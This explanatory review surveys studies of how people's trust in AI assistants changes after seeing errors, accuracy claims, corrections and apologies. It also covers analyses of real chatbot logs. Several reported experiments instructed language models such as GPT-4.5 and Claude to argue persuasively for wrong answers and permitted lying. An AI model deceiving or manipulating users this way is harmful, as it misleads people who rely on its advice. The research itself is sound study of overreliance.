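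A rough benchmark for the bids is the tool's success rate in the demonstrations multiplied by the 50-cent reward.

| Failures in ten demonstrations | Mean bid | Benchmark | Bid as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 84% |

Participants bid less for tools that had failed more often, and both drops were statistically significant. But bids fell by 6 cents between one failure and five, while the benchmark fell by 20 cents. Participants who had seen the best tool undervalued it the most.

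The comparison is loose for several reasons. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted they could write them as well as the imaginary user. Writing a prompt takes effort, and some people dislike risking money even at good odds. Participants also had earlier beliefs about AI tools. By the tally method, a drop of 6 cents makes sense for someone whose earlier expectation was as firm as if it came from about 23 past answers, which is quite plausible for a frequent chatbot user.

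The kind of error made little difference. The mean bid was $0.23 after failures on easy tasks and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of about three cents, half the drop from one failure to five. Anthis and colleagues also tested whether easy failures lowered bids at least as much as two additional hard failures would, within a margin of five cents. The test supported this for three easy failures compared with five hard ones, but not for one easy failure compared with three hard ones. It is not very informative, because the margin is almost as large as the entire drop from one failure to five.

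Some evidence suggested that easy failures mattered more than hard ones. Easy failures lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them by more than hard failures did (p = 0.036, one-sided). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This subgroup effect came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication.

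Averaging bids may also hide how people react to errors. Someone who learns that the tool fails at simple diagrams should bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, while someone who learns that it fails at complex ones should do the reverse. Across a balanced set of diagrams, both could have the same mean bid.

### Why easy errors hurt more in other studies

Failing an easy sum is stronger evidence that a person is bad at maths than failing a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it can mislead them.

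Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would fail 1% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, and a weak system would fail 20% and 70%. After one failure, the probability that the system is strong drops from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7) = 36% if the problem was hard, and to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2) = 5% if it was easy. This calculation is correct as long as problems that people find easy are also easy for the system. That was not true of the version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested in August 2023. It solved 82% of 414 school maths problems, against 67% for the average person, but it failed easy ones about as often as hard ones.

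In one experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, then estimated again after seeing it succeed or fail at a different problem. The regression results imply that failing an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. For participants judging another person instead of ChatGPT, the difference was about 11 points. People therefore treated failure on an easy problem as more revealing, but the effect was about half as large for ChatGPT as for a person.

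A second experiment used real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey can only return answers that people have already checked, but it sometimes misunderstands the question. When a user asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. The study used pairs of wrong answers that parents rated as equally useless, but they rated one answer in each pair as a much less reasonable misunderstanding. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 451 current or expecting parents the reasonable errors and 454 the unreasonable ones. Trust fell 75% more in the group that saw unreasonable errors. At the end, 39% of this group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the group that saw unreasonable errors (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the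 other group (about 15) went on to use Dewey.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange misunderstanding does not mean that the rest are bad. The parents could hardly have known this from the errors they saw. But a parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong. Such errors may therefore reduce trust the most and yet be among the least likely to mislead anyone.

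Easy errors may also seem worse because people notice them more easily. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed participants 30 sentences from descriptions of jackets and laptops, each labelled with one of the two products. Participants decided whether each label was right, without being told the answer, and then estimated how many had been right. In three of the groups, of 45 people each, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, for an accuracy of 73%. The wrong labels were on sentences that were easy to classify in one group ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), difficult in another, and impossible in the third ("I am going to buy a new cheap one").

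| Sentences with wrong labels | Labels that participants agreed with | Accuracy that they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible | 86% | 78% |

The estimates rose with the share of labels that participants had agreed with. People who saw errors on easy sentences spotted nearly all of them and counted them, but do not seem to have judged them especially harshly. People who faced impossible sentences often accepted the label when in doubt, so they missed many of the errors.

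In older experiments with an automated target-finding aid, errors on easy targets also undermined trust. There too, people could see for themselves that the aid had missed something obvious.

In the diagram experiment, by contrast, every participant learned about every failure, so easy failures were no more likely to be noticed than hard ones. Participants also saw ten results in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse, while those in the maths experiment saw only one. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a strange pattern of errors if the pattern is clear, much as they accept a calculator that can multiply but not talk. The maths and labelling studies measured beliefs, while the diagram study mainly measured bids, and its questionnaire showed an effect that the bids did not. Easy errors probably reduce trust more when people have to notice errors themselves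 or have seen only one, but none of these studies varies these conditions separately.

People also distinguish between false alarms and misses. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues with a tool that detected meeting requests in emails with 50% accuracy. Users accepted the tool more readily when they expected it to avoid misses than when they expected it to avoid false alarms. False alarms are probably easier to deal with because a user can dismiss a wrong suggestion but may never find out about a missed request.

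### Early and late errors

In the tally from the first section, a newcomer who sees one wrong answer and nine right ones ends up expecting 90% accuracy, whether the wrong answer came first or last. But a wrong first answer would lower the newcomer's expectation to 60%, while nine right answers would raise it to 98% before a wrong tenth answer brought it down to 90%. If the newcomer stops using any assistant that they expect to be right less than 70% of the time, they will quit after a wrong first answer and never see the nine right ones. An early error can thus do lasting damage to a user's trust even if the user weighs all evidence correctly.

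Users may also give early evidence too much weight, which psychologists call anchoring. Biswas and colleagues cite a study that found anchoring in people's reliance on AI systems that explain their answers. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), however, had 75 people do 40 rounds of a picture-recognition task with an automated aid and found evidence of a contrast effect, in which people judge an event against what came just before it. This effect would work against anchoring by making an error after a long run of successes feel worse than an error among other errors.

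If a system's accuracy changes over time, recent errors should count for more than old ones. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) had people estimate a system's accuracy after each of three rounds of image review. The gap between their estimates and the true accuracy depended strongly on how the accuracy had changed and on the round, which is consistent with their estimates lagging behind. Participants who gave the system feedback on its output also made lower estimates of its accuracy than those who only watched.

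These studies do not show whether the same error reduces trust more when it comes early or late. In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues randomised whether the easy or the hard tasks came first, but they used the order only as a control.

### Severity

If a system's errors have serious consequences, that is a good reason to rely on it less, but the severity of those consequences should not change how accurate a person expects it to be. A wrong answer that nobody acted on counts against the system's accuracy as much as one that made a traveller miss a flight.

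*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found an outcome bias, meaning that people judged the aid partly by how things turned out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) included an exploratory analysis of cases where people trusted an AI's prediction and it proved worse than their own. On the next task, they trusted the AI less and their own predictions were less accurate, although the AI was better than they were on average. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on the similar idea that people with low trust after one problem are more likely to reject a correct recommendation on the next.

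The most severe errors studied are those of driverless cars, where a mistake can kill someone. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which the car's own errors lowered trust more than problems caused by other drivers or the road. It also warns that such losses of trust can last a long time. The comparison shows that people care who caused a problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of severity. That would require testing the same mistake with milder and worse consequences.

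### Stated and observed accuracy

Users can also learn about errors from a number, such as a developer's claim that a system is 90% accurate. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports experiments on how much such a claim still matters once people have evidence of their own. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 of the 40 predictions, a screen showed them how accurate they and the model had been so far. They never learned which predictions were wrong, so the experiments measure the effect of knowing an error rate without seeing the individual errors.

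In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions. Some were given no accuracy figure, and others were told that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data. Those told 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often. Everyone then saw a feedback screen showing 80% accuracy. The initial figure still affected how often people switched after that, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation, down from 6.1%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect.

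The other two experiments changed the accuracy shown on the feedback screen. When the screen showed 100%, people still followed a model with a stated accuracy of 90% more than one with 60%. When it showed 55%, this difference was no longer significant, although a wider gap in stated accuracy, 90% against 50%, still mattered. At the same stated accuracy, people followed the model more when it had done better in the first 20 rounds.

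Much of this is sensible. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases correct about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is a weak reason to doubt the claim of 90% accuracy. It will get 11 or fewer correct only about 6 times in 100,000, so people who saw a score of 55% had good reason to conclude that the claim did not apply to the cases in front of them.

Yin and colleagues also found signs that people compared the model's score with their own. Trust tended to rise when the model outscored them, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. A company that advertises high accuracy may therefore lose trust over a performance that would otherwise have increased it.

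People can also misread stated accuracy figures. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants trying to detect deception with a machine's help trusted its predictions more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed nearly all of this effect. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies made the figure easier to understand but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system.

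### What a run of good answers restores

The tally also gives a benchmark for recovery. A user who expects 90% accuracy and sees one error needs to see nine right answers in a row to return to 90%, however firm the expectation was. A firm expectation falls less after an error but also rises more slowly. If the system is right 90% of the time after the error, the user's expectation approaches 90% but never quite reaches it.

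*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked the recovery of trust in a game of 60 questions. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't already know the answers. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. They then learned whether the AI was right. After ten ordinary questions, the AI gave some groups a run of wrong answers with high confidence. For the rest of the game, it was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence again helped participants judge whether an answer was right.

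| Confident errors in a row | Mean bet up to question 40 | Mean bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Five errors clearly lowered them, but seven or nine did not lower them further. In the group that saw five, bets had not recovered by the last third of the game, more than 25 questions later.

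Some lasting caution was justified, because five extra errors reduce the share of right answers over the whole game from about 70% to 64% and show that the AI's confidence can mislead. But late in the game, the group that saw five errors judged the answers almost as well as the group that saw none, and still bet 1.5 cents less. They had apparently relearned when to believe the AI without regaining confidence in their own judgement of it. The bets therefore measure people's confidence in their own judgement as well as their trust in the AI.

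### Corrections, apologies and explanations

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but participants rated Drew more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 on a seven-point scale) than when Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the web page (4.76) corrected it.

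Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to the credibility of the chatbot, Drew. Their experiment shows only that self-correction left credibility higher than the other corrections did, because the study had no error-free group and participants didn't rate Drew's trustworthiness before the error. The higher rating is also justified only if Drew would catch its other mistakes, which the experiment couldn't test because the researchers scripted both the mistake and the correction.

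*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations by robots. Sen and Lee report that none of these fully restored trust after repeated failures in earlier robot research, whereas showing that the robot had improved raised trust above its starting level. This fits the results of Reich, Kaju and Maglio on algorithms that learn.

The best wording for an apology depends on the error and perhaps on the machine. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between a chatbot's apologies to a fictional user. They generally preferred an apology that explained what had gone wrong. But after a sexist career suggestion they preferred one that acknowledged the user's feelings, and after an invented citation they had no clear preference. The study measured which apology people liked, not whether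 they would trust the chatbot again, and every apology came with a successful fix.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine should accept the blame. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which accepting responsibility preserved trust better than shifting blame. They also cite Kim and Song, who found that human-like agents did better when they blamed themselves and machine-like agents did better when they blamed their surroundings. This difference might reconcile the other two results.

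All of these methods can restore more trust than the system deserves. According to *Perfection Not Required?*, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people's distrust grew after they saw an automated aid make errors, unless they were told why it might err. But the explanation also increased reliance when the aid did not merit it. Ehrlich and colleagues similarly found that people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation when it came with a good reason.

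## Experiments with chatbots whose errors are or are not revealed

If the traveller in the first section had packed no liquids, they might never have found out that the assistant was wrong, and so would have had no reason to trust it less. The forecasting experiments could not compare the effects of revealed and unrevealed errors on trust, because everyone who watched the model also saw the correct answers.

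*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read a language model's step-by-step reasoning, sometimes with a planted flaw. People who noticed the flaw reported much less trust in the model than people who missed it. Those who missed it gave ratings close to those for sound reasoning. Noticing the flaw may not have caused the lower trust, since people who already distrusted the model may have read more carefully. When the flaw was a missing step, people overlooked it in nearly 60% of cases.

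People can also learn about errors from someone else. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that their experience of chatbots' false but plausible answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group had apparently not known about the problem until they saw an example in the questionnaire.

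To find out whether learning of an error changes reliance, researchers have to randomly assign who learns of it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in the third of four experiments. The first two tested revealed and unrevealed errors separately.

### With and without feedback

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions were counterintuitive, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that speeds up. Students got 49% of them right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

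Each participant then texted with "an advisor" about five of the questions, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" model did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" model never did. In the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's own answer, and the main measure was how many participants switched answers.

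In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. They were unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. After four conversations with the helpful model, 95% switched to its answer, compared with 80% for the mixed model and 61% for the unhelpful one.

So most students accepted the unhelpful model's answer right after seeing it get four out of four wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched anyway because they were close to guessing. Switching could also be reasonable. A student with a confidence of 21 was about 60% sure of their own answer, by the researchers' conversion. In the tally from the first section, four errors lower the accuracy a regular user expects of the model from 90% to 75%, and lower a newcomer's estimate to 30%. If the model's errors are unrelated to the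 student's, the regular user should think the model's answer is 67% likely to be right and switch, while the newcomer should think it is 22% likely and not switch.

The students rated the unhelpful model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one, yet many still followed its advice. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for its wrong advice, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them.

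A good record also made the model's wrong answers more convincing. When the helpful model argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, 96% of students accepted it.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who received no feedback. The model's record then made no difference. On the last question, 90% switched with the helpful model, 88% with the mixed one and 89% with the unhelpful one.

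The design made it especially hard to tell the models apart without feedback. Each student's first four questions were two they had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. The helpful model agreed with the two right answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones, while the unhelpful model did the reverse. Each model therefore agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so anyone who judged the models by their own beliefs would have found them equally good.

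In the first four conversations, when the model's answer contradicted the students' own, they accepted it 83% of the time if it came from the helpful model and 53% if it came from the unhelpful one. The gap was already present in the first conversation, so it came from the models' arguments and not from their track records. Students later estimated that the unhelpful model had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on it just as much.

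Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Students also gave in to the unhelpful model in about half of these arguments, and a student who accepts a wrong answer and never learns the truth will think the adviser was right.

### Confident users and one-line hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, and both ended with a question that students were unsure about. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of 420 students would receive feedback. This experiment ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

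About half of the students had conversations as before. The others saw only a static hint, one line naming the answer that "the LLM Assistant" gave as correct, with no argument. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer on the last question.

| | Conversation, helpful model | Conversation, unhelpful model | Hint, helpful model | Hint, unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
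| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

After conversations with feedback, students followed the helpful model about three times as often as the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful model slightly more often, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351).

The 67% is the share of students who gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of for a wrong one from the helpful model, which had been right every time before. They had some reason to doubt themselves, since the feedback had just shown that two of their other confident answers were wrong. But on this question, feedback on the model's earlier successes increased overreliance.

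Conversations persuaded many more students than hints did (42% against 17% overall). When students received feedback, those whose adviser had a bad record switched less often than those whose adviser had a good one, by about two thirds after conversations and three quarters after hints. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between these effects, although a secondary measure, the change in students' confidence, showed a larger effect for conversations (p = 0.049). Students may simply have learned how often the adviser was right and discounted its advice accordingly, while conversation may have made the advice more persuasive whatever the adviser's record.

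Conversation did have one advantage over hints, in that students were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first four conversations without feedback, students who disagreed with the model accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. With hints, they accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. A longer argument for a wrong answer may contain a step that looks false, while a one-line answer gives the reader no reasoning to check.

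### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited U.S. adults online and included 386 in the analysis. Some acted as advisers and, like the model, had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. The researchers switched to GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. All participants who made decisions received feedback, and their adviser was either helpful or mixed. These participants were about equally confident in their answers to all five questions, which makes the first and last conversations easier to compare.

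Across all conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, while the next table covers only those in which the adviser disagreed. The table's first row comes from the groups with a mixed adviser, because that adviser could be wrong in the first conversation as well as the last.

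| Share who switched to the adviser's answer | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 74% | 50% |
| Last conversation, after four right answers | 90% | 51% |
| Last conversation, after two right and two wrong answers | 55% | 45% |

On the last question, the advantage of a perfect record over a mixed one was 35 percentage points for the model but only 6 points for the humans, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

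People may think that machines behave more consistently than humans, which would make a machine's record a better guide to its next answer. But the human advisers also argued worse than the model. Their messages were about a quarter as long, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a right answer, compared with 4.8% for the model. One wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A participant who read this and then learned that the adviser's answer was right could reasonably attribute the right answer to luck.

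### Whether reliance only falls

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it more than they gain it. Reliance did start high in the fourth experiment, with 83% of participants switching answers when the model contradicted them in the first conversation, before it had a track record. That share rose to 90% after the model gave four right answers, but the increase was not statistically significant.

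However, this comparison understates the increase. The model was defending the right answer, which is easier, in most of those first conversations but in only half of the last ones. The fairer comparison in the table shows a rise from 74% to 90% after a perfect record. This 16-point gain is nearly as large as the 19-point loss after a mixed record. The gain was significant in that analysis (p = 0.041) but not in another that used all first conversations and adjusted for whether the model was right (p = 0.098).

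The third experiment also suggests that reliance can rise. Students who learned that the model had been right four times switched more often than those who received no feedback (67% against 38%). This increase was about as large as the decrease among students who learned that the model had been wrong four times (21% against 48% without feedback). In the first two experiments, about 90% of students switched even without feedback, so there was little room for an increase.

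Reliance therefore seems to respond to good news as well as bad when it starts low enough to rise. When people already expect a chatbot to be right nine times out of ten, their reliance can't rise much, so errors will affect it more than successes, as in the tally.

### Whether people punish machines more harshly

Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people react more strongly to a machine's error than to a human's. The fourth experiment supports this if judged by the drop in reliance. Participants switched much less often for a model with a mixed record than for one with a perfect record, while the human advisers' record hardly mattered.

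The result is different when measured by how much people rely on each adviser afterwards. After two errors in four answers, participants still switched to the model's answer 55% of the time, compared with 45% for humans with the same record and 51% for humans with a perfect one. The errors removed most of the model's initial advantage, but participants did not rely on it less than on humans. The model in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments had a similar initial advantage.

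Participants were also probably not punishing the machine for being a machine, because nobody told them what their adviser was. Of those who had talked to the model, 94% guessed correctly that it was an AI, but 53% of those who had talked to a human also thought their adviser was an AI. Among people with a human adviser, those who believed it was an AI switched about as often as those who believed it was human. Prahl and Van Swol's experiment is a better test of prejudice against machines, because it gave identical bad advice under different labels. Jones and colleagues compared a typical chatbot with a typical amateur, which is closer to the choice people face when they have a question.

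*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern over ten quiz questions. The researchers paired 354 people with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another 354 with human advisers, who could win a bonus for persuading them. For each question, they randomly told the adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers could win a bonus for accuracy and did not see the correct answers until the end.

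At the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than humans. Their compliance with Claude then fell by about 1 point per question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth, while compliance with humans stayed level. After Claude argued for a wrong answer to people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, compliance with Claude was 60.5%, down from 72.6%. After the same experience with human advisers, compliance was 59.1%, down from 60.0%.

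The drop after resisting Claude partly reflects who resisted. People who can confidently reject a persuasive wrong argument probably know more, so they would follow wrong advice less often regardless of what happened earlier. Liu and colleagues also found that the models' messages were more repetitive than the humans', so people may have tired of the style as well as become wary of the errors.

### Feedback from what users already know

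The people in this quiz became more sceptical of Claude without feedback, which seems to contradict the second and third experiments by Jones and colleagues. The questions probably explain the difference. People who took Liu and colleagues' quiz alone got 70% right, and some questions were very easy. One asked whether Edvard Munch is famous for *The Scream* or for *The Ballet of the Swan*, a painting that does not exist. Anyone who knew that Munch painted *The Scream* could tell that an adviser arguing for the other answer was wrong. On Jones and colleagues' questions, people's strongest beliefs were unreliable, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

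The scepticism in the quiz was also directed mainly at wrong answers. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, but by only 0.45 points when it argued for the right one, a drop that was not statistically significant. This resembles calibrated distrust, but the same people would probably be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on a subject they knew nothing about.

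*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports similar results from a small pilot study, mostly of nurses. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones even before they received feedback. Over 21 cases with feedback, trust fell in one series of cases and stayed fairly stable in the other, so repeated mistakes do not always reduce trust.

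People who lack the knowledge to spot an error can look the answer up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some participants always checked, while others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

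This limits what the people who most need feedback can learn. Someone who trusts chatbots and never checks them will seldom discover an error, so they have little reason to start checking. Yazan and colleagues also found that consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. Participants chose whether and where to look, so this result does not show that a second chatbot is the better check.

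Without such checks, people are rather poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, a news report on experiments about "cognitive surrender" to AI, reports that 359 participants followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. In signal detection terms, that is a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a strong bias toward accepting the chatbot's advice.

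### How far the results apply

The finding that a consistently wrong model loses no influence without feedback comes only from students at one American university, because the online adults in the fourth experiment all received feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so some may have accepted the model's advice to save effort. Liu and colleagues did offer bonuses for accuracy, which may be another reason people in their quiz became more resistant.

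The unhelpful model was also an extreme case. It was wrong every time, on questions that fool people, and was instructed to defend its answer and build rapport. An ordinary chatbot gets most simple questions right and may hedge or contradict itself when it is wrong, so its errors may be easier to notice than those in the experiments. But they are mixed in with many more correct answers, so users have less evidence that anything is wrong.

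Participants learned the right answer within minutes, from researchers they had no reason to doubt. Feedback outside the laboratory is rarely so quick or clear. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application may hear nothing for weeks, and a rejection could have many other causes. Five short conversations in one sitting are also weak evidence of the effect of hundreds over several months.

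Sometimes the chatbot itself reveals the error. In 8% of the conversations where the researchers told a language model to defend a wrong answer, it conceded that the participant was right or that its own answer was wrong. It conceded most often, in 54% of conversations, on a puzzle about when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The model had been told to argue for day 5, but the correct answer is day 9. Participants who had disagreed with the model from the start ended up with its assigned answer 71% of the time if it did not concede and 8% of the time if it did.

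The newer model, GPT-5, did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had dropped the puzzles that caused the most concessions, but even on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer. A model that follows instructions more reliably may give users fewer chances to discover that it has been told to mislead them.

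## What records of real chatbot conversations show

In ordinary use, people ask chatbots their own questions, and nobody tells them which answers were wrong. Some users have published their conversations or let researchers record them, and these records show how people reply when they doubt an answer.

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs come from 98,007 English-language conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT that users agreed to have recorded. Biswas and Lin used those from the United States up to July 2025.

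### Accepting, checking and challenging

A language model read each pair, along with some of the preceding conversation, and gave the user's message one of four labels:

- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- Checking: the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- Challenging: the user says that the answer is wrong or proposes a different one. A message that both checks and challenges counts as challenging.
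- Not qualifying: the answer contained nothing to check, or the user's message was unrelated to it or too ambiguous to classify.

About three quarters of the pairs (368,644) qualified. In 28.7% of those, the user checked or challenged the answer (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

One person then reviewed 650 of the messages without seeing the model's labels. The reviewer's labels matched 92% of the model's "challenging" labels, 89% of its "checking" labels and 81% of its "accepting" labels. Nobody else reviewed the messages, so it is unclear whether two people would label them the same way. The review also didn't measure what share of all the challenges the model had found.

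The 28.7% figure is probably too low because the model wrongly labeled some messages "accepting." Each of these messages was either a check or challenge, or a message that should not have counted at all, and both mistakes lower the share. If the reviewer's error rates held for the whole dataset, users questioned between 29% and 44% of the answers.

Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so this rate does not show how often users notice errors. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. People may have asked the newer model harder questions, or become more demanding by the time it came out. More frequent questioning does not necessarily mean that a model makes more errors.

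### Appeals to authority, hedges and refusals

Phrase matching found appeals to an outside authority in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, while 1.33% contained a web address. A check of about 20 matches suggested that only two thirds were genuine appeals, which would lower the share to about 21%, still about 16 times the share with an address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain an address.

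Biswas and Lin then estimated how the wording of an answer related to the user's next message, adjusting for topic, answer length, position in the conversation and model. The ratios in the table show how much a feature multiplied the chance of checking or challenging relative to the chance of accepting. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
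| Appeal to an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expression of confidence | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The ratios for web addresses adjust for the platform instead of the exact model, because so few answers contained one.

Users questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. They may have opened the link and found a problem, or the chatbots may have given links mostly on disputed subjects. The records don't show which explanation is right, but researchers could find out with an experiment that changes only the wording or the citations.

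Expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking than challenging. The difference was clearer in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where users checked uncertain answers about 1.3 percentage points more often than other answers and challenged them 2.9 points less often. A programmer told that the cause "may be" a missing file has a reason to ask how to check, but little to contradict.

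Users reacted most strongly to refusals. In conversations that began with a search for information, they challenged refusals 17 percentage points more often than other answers and checked them 3 points more often. Many of these challenges were probably complaints about getting no help, so they are weak evidence of whether users trust the chatbot's facts.

Overall, the wording of an answer was a poor predictor of whether the user would question it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, wording alone scored 0.55. The opening request and the position in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.59, and everything together scored 0.62.

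### Whether one challenge leads to another

At first sight, users who challenged one answer in these conversations were more likely to question the next, as we would expect if catching an error makes people suspicious.

| Previous message | Next: accepting | Next: checking | Next: challenging | Next: not qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checking | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
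| Challenging | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

Users challenged an answer 34.6% of the time if they had challenged the previous one, but only 10.1% of the time if they had accepted it, a gap of about 25 points. Part of this gap could come from conversations that are contentious from start to finish, perhaps because the task is hard or the user is demanding. To test this, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation. The gap was still 18 points, so message order accounted for only about 6 points. For checking, order accounted for about 3 points of a 14-point gap.

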